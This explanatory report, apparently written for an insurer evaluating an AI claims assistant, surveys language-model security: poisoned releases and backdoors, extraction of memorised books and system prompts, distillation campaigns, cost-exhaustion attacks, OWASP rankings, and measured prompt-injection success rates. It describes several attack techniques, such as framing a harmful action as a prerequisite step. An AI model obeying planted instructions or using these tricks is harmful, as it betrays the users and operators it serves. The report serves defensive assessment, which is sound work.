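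Customers escaped if they had set their systems to use one exact version instead of automatically taking the newest. They included users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the software with everything it needs to run.

On 21 October, LiteLLM reports, its own release system "built, signed and published" another malicious version, despite security improvements made after March. The release reached the public container images as well as PyPI, so using the image gave no protection this time. The digital signature correctly showed that the release came from LiteLLM's system, but an attacker controlled that system.

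### What the available checks miss

A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code, so a customer can check whether a download has been altered by comparing its hash with the one the supplier published. Provenance records document who made a model, dataset or package, and from what. Both are worth having, but a model can be poisoned even if its hash matches and its provenance record is accurate.

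| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Copies from unknown or imitation suppliers | Poison that a reputable developer collected without noticing; a hijacked release system |
| File hashes | Changes made after the supplier published the hash | Anything already in the file |
| Fixed versions and a waiting period for new ones | Malicious releases that others discover quickly | Slow discoveries; urgent security fixes also arrive late unless someone makes an exception |
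| Malware scans of model files | Malicious code | Backdoors in the weights |
| Filtering of training data | Gibberish and repetitive text | False claims in ordinary prose |
| Searches for triggers | Some backdoors with a fixed response | Triggers based on a subject or idea; models whose weights the customer cannot obtain |

PyPI suggests waiting, for example, three days before installing a new release. That would have kept out all three malicious LiteLLM releases, which were gone from PyPI within hours. It would not help against a poisoned model that people have used for a year without noticing the problem.

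Filters can also miss poison that reads like ordinary text. Graf and colleagues tested using one model to rewrite training text before another model learns from it. The rewriting removed the poison that relied on gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims remained. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, documents that stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose worked better than imitation chat transcripts, which would be easier to spot.

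The most direct check is to search a finished model for triggers, and Microsoft published a promising method for doing this in February 2026. Models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Microsoft's scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text and picks out suspicious fragments. It then tests whether each fragment dominates the model's internal calculations and makes its output unusually predictable. The scanner can sometimes detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate it.

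Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion weights and reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on a harder task, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested.

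Triggers that are ideas may be even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor trigger was an obsession with a fictional series. To see whether the trigger would surface, the researchers had the model generate 512 passages without a prompt, and only one was related to it. They tested the idea behind the scanner's first step, not the complete scanner.

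In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) sum up a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors. They consider detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, and conclude that nobody can be certain a model is clean after an attempted repair. An insurer that finds a backdoor should therefore replace the model, and should be sceptical if a supplier says it has "removed" one.

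Nobody can guarantee clean data, so Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. The insurer's payment limit, for example, applies no matter what caused the model to request the money.

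## Extracting information, copying the model and exhausting its resources

A payment limit does not stop the claims assistant from revealing information in a reply. An extraction attack can take four kinds of thing, and the remedy for each depends on where it is and how the attacker reaches it.

| What the attacker takes | Where it is | How the attacker gets it | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training data | The model's weights | Supplies the start of a text and asks for the rest | The people the data describes, or the copyright owner |
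| System prompt | The context | Asks for it, openly or in disguise | The organisation that wrote it |
| Private documents | The context, once a search has fetched them | Asks a question that brings them up | Customers, and the organisation that holds their files |
| The model's abilities | The weights, but visible in the answers | Collects many answers and trains another model on them | The model's provider |

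### Memorised training data

Models memorise parts of their training data. Microsoft's backdoor scanner uses this, and attackers can exploit it too. If an attacker supplies the opening of a memorised passage, the model may produce the rest. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers who already know more can extract more, and that larger models are more likely to reproduce training data exactly.

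Some commercial models can be made to reproduce most of a novel. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book without a jailbreak. For the other two models, the researchers had to try randomly garbled versions of the request until one worked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the book after 258 attempts. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, so coincidence cannot explain the matches.

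These were the best results, and most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The researchers had mostly picked books that another model had memorised heavily. They ran the tests in 2025, on models that newer ones have since replaced. Still, the tests show that a model trained to refuse such requests can keep the text in its weights. Ahmed and colleagues also cite a German ruling against OpenAI that both the memorised text and the extracted copy can infringe copyright. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote.

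The insurer's own exposure comes mainly from fine-tuning. If a supplier trains the model further on past claims, a handler who types the first lines of a medical report might get the rest, even without permission to open that file. Nobody can set access rights on a sentence in the model's weights, as they can on a file in a database, and deleting the file does not remove its text from the weights. The information the model reveals may also be wrong. Vassilev and colleagues report that certain models revealed details such as email addresses more than 8% of the time, but could attribute them to the wrong person.

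### Finding out whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was included also learns the neighbour's diagnosis, even if the model never repeats any of the record.

The simplest method works because models predict text from their training data better than other text. The attacker measures the model's error on the record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below a threshold. But some records are easy for any model to predict. In stronger methods, the attacker therefore trains comparison models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles.

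Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest methods on models of up to 1 billion weights. It beat guessing, but in practical settings it scored below 0.7. This score is the probability that the method ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that such attacks weaken as models grow because larger models train on more data and see each text fewer times, so each record affects the model less. These results should not reassure the insurer, because fine-tuning a model repeatedly on a few thousand claims creates the opposite conditions.

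### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the finished model. The usual training method caps each record's influence on the weights and adds random noise. The guarantee compares training with and without one record. For any result that training could produce,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record),

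and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The developer chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. Suppose an attacker thinks the chance that a certain claim was in the training data is 50%. After studying the model, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, and at most 73% sure if ε is 1. Many developers use a looser version that also allows a small probability of leaking more.

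Stronger privacy usually makes the model less accurate, so developers often choose large values of ε. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US census, which used 19.61. At that value the formula would allow an attacker to become almost certain, though real attacks may achieve much less. A supplier's statement that it uses differential privacy therefore means little without the value of ε. Vassilev and colleagues also recommend tests in which testers put invented records into the training data and then try to extract them from the model.

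The guarantee has other limits. If a customer has ten letters in the data and each counts as a separate record, the ε for that customer is ten times as large. Differential privacy also does not hide facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of claims that involve whiplash, or prevent anyone from copying the model. Because it covers only training, it does not protect a medical report that the application retrieves and adds to the context.

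### Why a system prompt should never hold a secret

A model can repeat its system prompt like any other text in its context. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed requests extracted more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of models and test data. An application can compare each reply with the prompt and block close matches, but an attacker could get around this by asking for a translation. Vassilev and colleagues consider such defences unproven.

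The 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks has a separate entry for "hidden context exposure", which also covers tool descriptions and policy information. According to SC Media, OWASP warns developers against storing passwords in this hidden text and advises them not to rely on it alone to enforce a rule.

A rule in a prompt can itself be a secret. If the insurer's prompt tells the model to flag repair bills above $400 for the fraud team, a claimant who extracts the prompt can avoid the check by submitting a bill for $399. The insurer should put that threshold in the payment software, so that the model never receives it.

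### When one customer sees another's file

Suppose the insurer opens its chat window to customers. Two of them are named Anna Keller, and both were in car accidents this year. One asks how her injury claim is going. The search uses an account that can open every file, and it returns the other woman's medical report because it matches the question well. The assistant summarises the report, so the customer learns the other woman's diagnosis even though nobody has attacked the system.

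A customer could do the same on purpose by asking about a neighbour. Vassilev and colleagues note that a user may also get the full text of a document the application was only supposed to summarise, sometimes just by asking for it. In both cases the fault is that the search account has too many permissions. If the search can open only the file of the customer who is logged in, the other report never enters the context, so no prompt can extract it.

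A supplier may also keep several companies' documents in one search system. SC Media reports that OWASP warns attackers may be able to infer information about other customers' documents in such systems, even with login controls in place. The insurer should ask the supplier how it separates each customer's documents.

Employees can leak a file by pasting it into a public chatbot. The provider might store the text or train a model on it, and that model could memorise the file. OWASP ranks sensitive information disclosure second on its list of risks and describes accidental input by users as a typical cause, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

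After a leak, the insurer should therefore check how the file got out. If the context contained a file that the user had no right to see, the insurer has to fix the access rights and find out who else received such files. If an outsider's planted text made the assistant send the file out, the incident is a prompt injection. If an employee pasted the file into a chatbot, the insurer's own application may have no record of it. In that case, the insurer should ask the chatbot's provider to delete the text and give staff an approved tool for the same work.

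### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can learn something about a model's internal structure by querying it. Vassilev and colleagues describe research that recovered one layer of commercial models this way. A developer can also use distillation to copy a model's abilities without having its weights. The developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. The strong model can also grade the other model's answers during training. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

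AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In 2026, American companies accused Chinese competitors of distilling theirs without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Resellers ran large networks of accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. Each prompt could look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on one narrow skill were a sign of distillation.

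In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting about 28.8 million outputs in just over six weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *How China is threatening US national security through AI theft*. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The same month, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint warning, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

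In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new protections had cut the data that distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. One measure stops an account from using reasoning that an unrelated account obtained. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the figures come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the protections will hold. Some outside support comes from an unnamed source, who told reporters that safeguards against distillation had helped delay the Chinese company Z.ai's next flagship model.

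Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its safeguards block, even if the customer did nothing wrong. It says the rate of mistaken blocks is below 0.1%.

### The dispute over when distillation is an attack

Anthropic's head of public policy called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage", according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure over China’s AI surge amid ‘distillation’ accusations*. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model performs well because of distillation, and attributes the performance to changes in the model's design. China's embassy called the US government's accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

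Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The figures also do not show how much those companies gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that most distillation is fairly benign and that the effect of the campaigns described in February was very mixed. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, or less than 1%.

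US law does not settle whether a competitor may copy a model by collecting its answers. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, explains that US copyright does not protect text written by a machine, and that a ban in a provider's terms binds only the customers who accepted them. US hacking law requires unauthorised access, which a paying customer does not need. Trade secret law might help providers. An appeals court found that a competitor acted improperly when it used a bot to copy 43 million insurance quotes from a public website, even though anyone could look up a single quote. But the website's owner had never permitted bulk copying, while a model's provider sells access to its answers. Ruwitch (2026) reported in July, in *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft*, that no court had yet tested these arguments. He also quotes the law professor Anupam Chander, who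 points out that AI companies have themselves defended learning from other people's copyrighted work as fair use.

The word "attack" fits best when someone uses fake accounts, evades a ban or extracts reasoning that the provider hides. It is harder to justify when a customer openly pays for answers and trains a model on them, because that may be only a breach of contract.

The provider bears most of the loss. According to Mediafax's *Companii americane acuză firme chineze că au copiat modele AI*, Google believes such copying does not affect ordinary users. However, Anthropic warns that an illicitly distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so an insurer considering a cheap model should test whether it refuses harmful requests. An insurer that trains its own model on a provider's answers should also read the contract, because the major providers forbid using their models'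 answers to train competing systems.

### Attacks that run up costs or stop the service

Providers usually charge by the token, and every token takes computing time. An attacker can therefore run up a bill or slow a service by sending very long documents or asking questions that need very long answers. Agents are especially exposed because the application resends the entire context to the model at each step, including the results of earlier steps. If a planted sentence makes the claims assistant open one web page after another, each step costs more than the last.

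If the context starts with c tokens and each call to the model adds g more, then n calls process

n × c + g × n(n − 1)/2

tokens of input. Suppose the context starts with 5,000 tokens and each call adds 1,000, of which the model wrote 200. Assume also that the provider charges $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output, with no discount for repeated text. An ordinary claim that takes five calls then uses 35,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and costs 12 cents. A claim that drives the assistant through 200 calls uses 20.9 million tokens of input and 40,000 of output, and costs $63.30. It takes 40 times as many calls but costs about 530 times as much.

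The next table shows what would happen if an attacker sent 1,000 such emails in one night.

| Limit | Cost if all come from one address | Cost if each comes from a different address | Effect on honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $63,300 | $63,300 | Slower service |
| Five emails per sender per day | About $317 | $63,300 | Busy garages have to wait |
| 20 calls per claim | $930 | $930 | Handlers have to finish complicated claims |
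| $500 per day in total | $500 | $500 | The assistant stops during the eighth malicious email |
| 20 calls per claim and $500 per day | $500 | $500 | The assistant stops during the 538th malicious email |

OWASP calls this risk unbounded consumption and moved it from tenth to sixth place in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP recommends quotas on how many requests one source can make in a given time. In the example, such a quota works only if the attacker keeps using the same address. A determined attacker can easily avoid that, as the distillers did with thousands of accounts. A limit on calls per claim works regardless of who sent the email. A daily spending limit caps the bill, but it also lets an attacker shut the assistant down with eight emails. The insurer could reduce that risk by combining the limits and reserving part of the budget for known customers.

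Limits inside the application do not help if someone steals the insurer's access key and uses the model directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole companies' AI access keys from their software vendors and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The insurer should also ask its provider to set a spending limit and an alert on the key.

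Some attacks stop the service while using hardly any tokens. Vassilev and colleagues describe planted instructions that make a model begin its reply with an end-of-text marker, which leaves the reply empty. Other instructions make the model replace letters with lookalike characters that the next program cannot process. The insurer's bill would look normal or even fall, so the insurer should also monitor how many claims the assistant completes.

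## How often attacks happen and how often they succeed

To decide how much to spend on protecting its claims assistant, the insurer would like to know how many people will attack it in a year and how likely each is to succeed. Nobody has a good figure for the number of attackers. There are plenty of figures for the success rate, but most describe something narrower than a buyer is likely to assume.

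### The OWASP ranking

Many companies take their list of language model risks from the Top 10 for LLM Applications, published by the non-profit security foundation OWASP. Hundreds of security practitioners contribute to it, and in earlier editions their votes alone set the order. For the August 2026 edition, OWASP also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. According to the security company ReversingLabs, OWASP built programs to sort the records by type, and 6,639 of them had enough detail for this. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the votes counted for 75% of the final ranking and the incidents for 25%. The project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the practitioners' votes.

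Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) compares the new order with the previous one.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text that makes the model depart from its instructions |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of personal, financial or confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | Too many functions, permissions or unsupervised actions |
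| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Compromised models, datasets and software packages |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with what a model learns |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Runaway costs and overloaded services |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong output that people or programs act on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of system prompts and other hidden text |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search systems that fetch documents |
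| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Software that uses the model's output without checking it |

Two entries ranked very differently in the practitioner vote and the incident data. Practitioners placed misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top of the incident data, which lifted it two places. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten if only incidents had counted.

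This contrast arises partly because the list includes misinformation, which needs no attacker. A model can invent a policy clause on its own. The incident data therefore mixes attacks with accidents, and a risk can rank low because ordinary errors are so common. The insurer's own records will probably show the same pattern, with far more wrong answers than break-ins.

### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

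OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. On this view, the count understates the risk. Another possible explanation is that practitioners overrate the threat and few criminals attempt it.

We can't tell from the incident data which explanation is right, because strong defences and a shortage of attackers would both produce a low count. The best evidence would be the number of attempts that companies block, but most of those records are in private logs. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them, which fits poorly with OWASP's explanation. If he is right, the models' own defences cannot be the reason for the low count. Either the controls around the models are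 stopping the attacks, or many successful attacks are going unnoticed.

Some of the people behind the list would benefit if companies accepted OWASP's view. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) names several security companies among its sponsors, and Wilson is an executive at another, Exabeam. These ties do not make the ranking wrong, since a security company could sell protection against any of the ten risks. But it is hard to disprove the argument that few incidents are a sign of good defence, so it needs support from people who have counted attempted attacks.

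A third possibility is that the databases are a poor place to look for these attacks. Vulnerability databases list flaws in products, not the times criminals exploited them. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, has an entry although there is no evidence that criminals used it. If a claimant tricked the insurer's assistant into paying for worn brakes, the loss would probably appear in the insurer's accounts as a mistaken payment and not in any public database.

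The records are also difficult to sort. When a planted sentence makes an agent send out a customer's file, the case involves prompt injection, excessive agency and disclosure of sensitive information. If the report describes only the leak, it contains nothing that would lead a program to classify it as prompt injection. About one record in seven lacked enough detail to be classified at all.

### What scans of the public web found

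In April 2026 two companies published the results of searching live web pages for prompt injections, showing attempts rather than reported incidents. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. It looked for phrases common in injections, had its Gemini model judge whether each match was part of the page's ordinary text, and had people check the results. In early trials, most matches were articles about prompt injection.

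Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden requests for AI assistants to change their tone. Others told assistants how to summarise the page, promoted the site's business or tried to keep AI programs away. Google found a small number that aimed to steal data or delete files, and judged them crude. Few attackers seemed to be using the methods researchers had published the year before. Injections classed as malicious increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no page counts, so the rise could amount to very few pages.

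Forcepoint's report on its own search is more alarming. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes instructions on ten sites, including one to send $5,000 through PayPal and one to delete files that may have been backups. He concludes that attackers are actively using the technique, and that the wording some sites share is a sign of organised tools. But he identifies no victims, and several of the instructions look like jokes or self-promotion. One asks assistants to credit the site's author and to keep inserting the word "cows". Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

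In a larger academic study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 suspicious phrases and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. These pages belonged to only 285 sites. One instruction, which tells assistants to send users to a different site, appeared 1,262 times on a single site, so counting injections can make the problem look far more widespread than counting sites does.

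About 81% of the injections came from the site's own operator. Many of these operators appear to be defending against AI programs that copy their pages. Only 220 of the injections were in comments and similar user contributions. The most common instruction in the study's full collection, which also drew on two other search services, told the model to return random numbers.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such instructions work. They ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages that contained injections. When given only a page's plain text, smaller models complied up to 8% of the time. When the researchers kept the page's formatting code, which shows where a passage sits on the page, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

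These results partly support OWASP's explanation, because models resisted most of the crude attempts. They fit the rival explanation better, because the searches found little sign of skilled attackers. However, all three searches relied on known phrases. They would have missed the line in the garage invoice, which is worded like one of the insurer's file notes, and the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned an AI system. They also did not cover private email, where a thief targeting a particular insurer would strike. The results suggest that serious attempts on the open web were rare in early 2026, but they provide little evidence about targeted ones.

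Prompt injection's first place in the OWASP list therefore reflects how much practitioners worry about it, and is not a forecast that it will cause the most incidents. That worry may be justified if a single successful attack could cause a large loss. To learn about its own exposure, the insurer can keep the suspicious emails that its filters catch and have someone regularly read a random sample of the emails they let through.

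### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single attempt fails, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n attempts fail.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that strong injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had a 4.7% chance of success on one attempt. At that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and 99% in 100. Anthropic reported 33.6% and 63%, so repeated attempts helped attackers a great deal, but less than predicted.

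The main reason is probably that 4.7% is an average over targets of very different difficulty. Suppose, for example, that no attack in the test could succeed in 37% of the scenarios, and that each attempt had a 7.5% chance in the other 63%. The average for one attempt would still be 4.7%, but repeated attempts could succeed in at most 63% of the scenarios.

| Attempts | Formula, 4.7% in every scenario | Invented mixture | Reported for Claude Opus 4.5 |
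|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 34.1% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63% |

Other mixtures would fit about as well, so the close match does not prove that 37% of the scenarios were safe. But the example shows why an average can mislead a buyer. An attacker has a 90% chance of success within 30 attempts in the vulnerable scenarios and no chance in the others. The insurer cannot tell from the average which kind of scenario its one claims assistant resembles.

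Attempts can also fail together because they are alike. If a trick fails against a model, the next nine rewordings will probably fail too. But an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, and the formula would then underestimate the danger. A measured rate for 10 or 100 attempts is therefore more useful than one calculated from the rate for a single attempt.

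### One model, many success rates

Newer models resist repeated attacks much better. In Gray Swan's standard test, attacks on Claude Opus 5, from summer 2026, succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.0% of the time. The formula would predict about 3%, based on the model's 0.2% rate for one attempt. This test differed from the earlier one on Opus 4.5, so comparing their results does not show exactly how much resistance improved.

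Attack success rates for the same model can also differ widely between tests, depending on the safeguards, the kind of attack and the number of attempts. For example, attacks through a web browser sometimes worked on Claude Opus 5 without its extra safeguards but never with them. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 99.95% of attacks in an OpenAI test, but one persistent attacker in five got through in Gray Swan's test. A salesperson could truthfully quote the first figure, and a competitor the second, without mentioning the test conditions.

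The 99.95% figure needs particular care because it comes from direct injections by GPT-Red, OpenAI's own attack program. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red as a model that learns by practising against defending models. It is rewarded when an attack works, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting and finishing their original task. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks in training every release since GPT-5.3. The figure therefore shows that GPT-5.6 Sol has learned to resist a program whose attacks were used in its training, which is useful, but other attackers may use different methods.

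Longer conversations can also change the results. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports a test of 15 commercial models by Cisco, which sells security products. Cisco sent the models 30,090 single messages and held 1,456 longer conversations in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request or split it into parts. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded with 2.7% of the single messages and in 24.7% of the conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%. A buyer who compared only the single-message rates would prefer GPT-5.4, even though attacks on it succeeded more often than attacks on Opus 4.6 in longer conversations.

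That reversal could be due to chance, because there were only about 97 conversations per model (1,456 in total). The general pattern is firmer, since only three of the 15 models, all from Amazon, were more vulnerable to single messages than to conversations. Turning on step-by-step reasoning cut the attacks' success rate in conversations with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%.

Cisco calls all of these attacks prompt injections, but its tests included requests for hate speech and other prohibited content, which are closer to jailbreaks. Cisco also tested the models without the controls that a finished product would add. The insurer could use the results to judge an assistant that talks to customers, but they are of little use for judging the risk from an instruction hidden in an invoice, because the attacker usually can't send a follow-up message.

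### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A supplier can test a defence with little effort by running a published list of attacks against it. The list stays the same however the defence works, but a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack in response. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

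Two of the defences change the wording of the context. One marks which parts to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. With these defences, fixed attacks on agents doing office tasks had a success rate as low as 1%. The researchers then used a program that wrote attacks, tested and scored them, and built new ones from the best. Its success rate was above 95% against both defences. Against a third defence, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the program.

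The program often succeeded with simple tricks. One was to present the harmful action as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request did not help against this attack, because the agent treated the harmful action as part of that request.

Attackers gained a further advantage when they knew how the defence worked. One defence runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. The program beat it 76% of the time without details of its design, and 95% of the time when the researchers supplied them. A supplier who keeps a design secret may therefore gain some protection, but would lose it if the design leaked.

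The figures above 90% don't predict how often attacks on the insurer would succeed either. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. In tests of filters, the attack program also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a claimant emailing the insurer would not see. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, the kind the web scans mostly found. A fixed test suggests how a product will cope with copied attacks, and an adaptive test suggests how it will cope with a determined thief.

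In 2025 people were still better than programs at attacking language models. More than 500 people took part in an online contest that formed part of the study. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, they collectively succeeded every time, while the program succeeded 69% of the time. By July 2026 OpenAI had evidence that a program could do better than people. On a recreated version of Gray Swan's prompt injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, according to Help Net Security, while human testers succeeded in only a small share.

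After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the machine to cut the price of one item to 50 cents, sell an expensive new item for the same amount and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, but other groups can build their own attack programs. Buyers may soon learn much less than they used to from a test in which a few consultants spend a week trying to break a product.

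Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have "saturated" the commonly used tests of resistance, scoring so well that the tests no longer separate a strong model from a very strong one. A near-perfect score on an old public test is now weak evidence, even if the supplier reports it honestly.

### Why a larger pile of attacks may cover less

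Suppliers sometimes cite the number of successful attacks they found and used to improve a product. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November 2026 study that shows why a large number can mislead. Researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One tool, PISmith, succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. The other, RL-Hammer, succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

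The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that were new to both. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst result, attackers hijacked 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The researchers had chosen those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates are higher than they would be for ordinary tasks. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four comparisons.

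The likely cause is that once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it tends to reuse that trick on other tasks. Both tools have checks to encourage variety, but these compare wording. RL-Hammer's developers had noticed their tool passing the check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on the results may get thousands of examples of one trick and very few of others.

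*PIPETTE* (2026), which reports the study, tests this idea by scoring how well the techniques in a collection account for attacks from an unrelated source. The researchers recalculated the score as each collection grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on one model and 0.35 on another, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the first two rounds. The researchers' own tool, which earns an extra reward for trying a new technique, reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

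Models trained with the new method did well, but they too did better in fixed tests than in adaptive ones. Zorz reports that ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, while attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. An agent can also avoid being hijacked by giving up whenever it sees something suspicious, but the training did not make the agent uselessly cautious. One model completed 61.86% of ordinary tasks before the training and 64.95% afterwards.

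### Questions for a vendor who quotes a rate

Suppose a vendor tells the insurer that only 1% of attacks get past its product. If 20 people a year attack the claims assistant and each tries once, the insurer can expect an average of one success every five years. If each person makes 50 independent attempts, about 40% of the attackers will succeed at least once, which is roughly eight people a year. The vendor's figure is consistent with both outcomes, so the insurer needs to ask for more information.

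| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Is the rate a share of attempts, or of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded? | The second can be many times higher for the same product. |
| What were the measured rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts? | A formula can overstate or understate what a persistent attacker achieves. |
| Did the attackers know how the defence works and revise their attacks? | Defences that held against fixed attacks have failed against adaptive ones. |
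| Did you train the product on attacks from the same list or the same attack tool? | The product may have learned that tool's habits. |
| How many different techniques did you try, and which one worked best? | Thousands of attacks may be rewordings of a few tricks. |
| Did you test direct injections, indirect injections or jailbreaks, and through which route? | A chat test says little about emails, invoices or photographs. |
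| Which version, settings and safeguards did you test, and are they the ones we would receive? | A safeguard that is off by default does not protect a customer who leaves it off. |
| What counted as a success, and who checked? | Some tests exclude attacks that the agent reports to its user, and automated judges make mistakes. |
| How many honest tasks did the product complete, with and without the defence? | A product that refuses everything would have a perfect security score. |
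| How many scenarios did you test? | Zero successes in a small test is compatible with a real weakness. |

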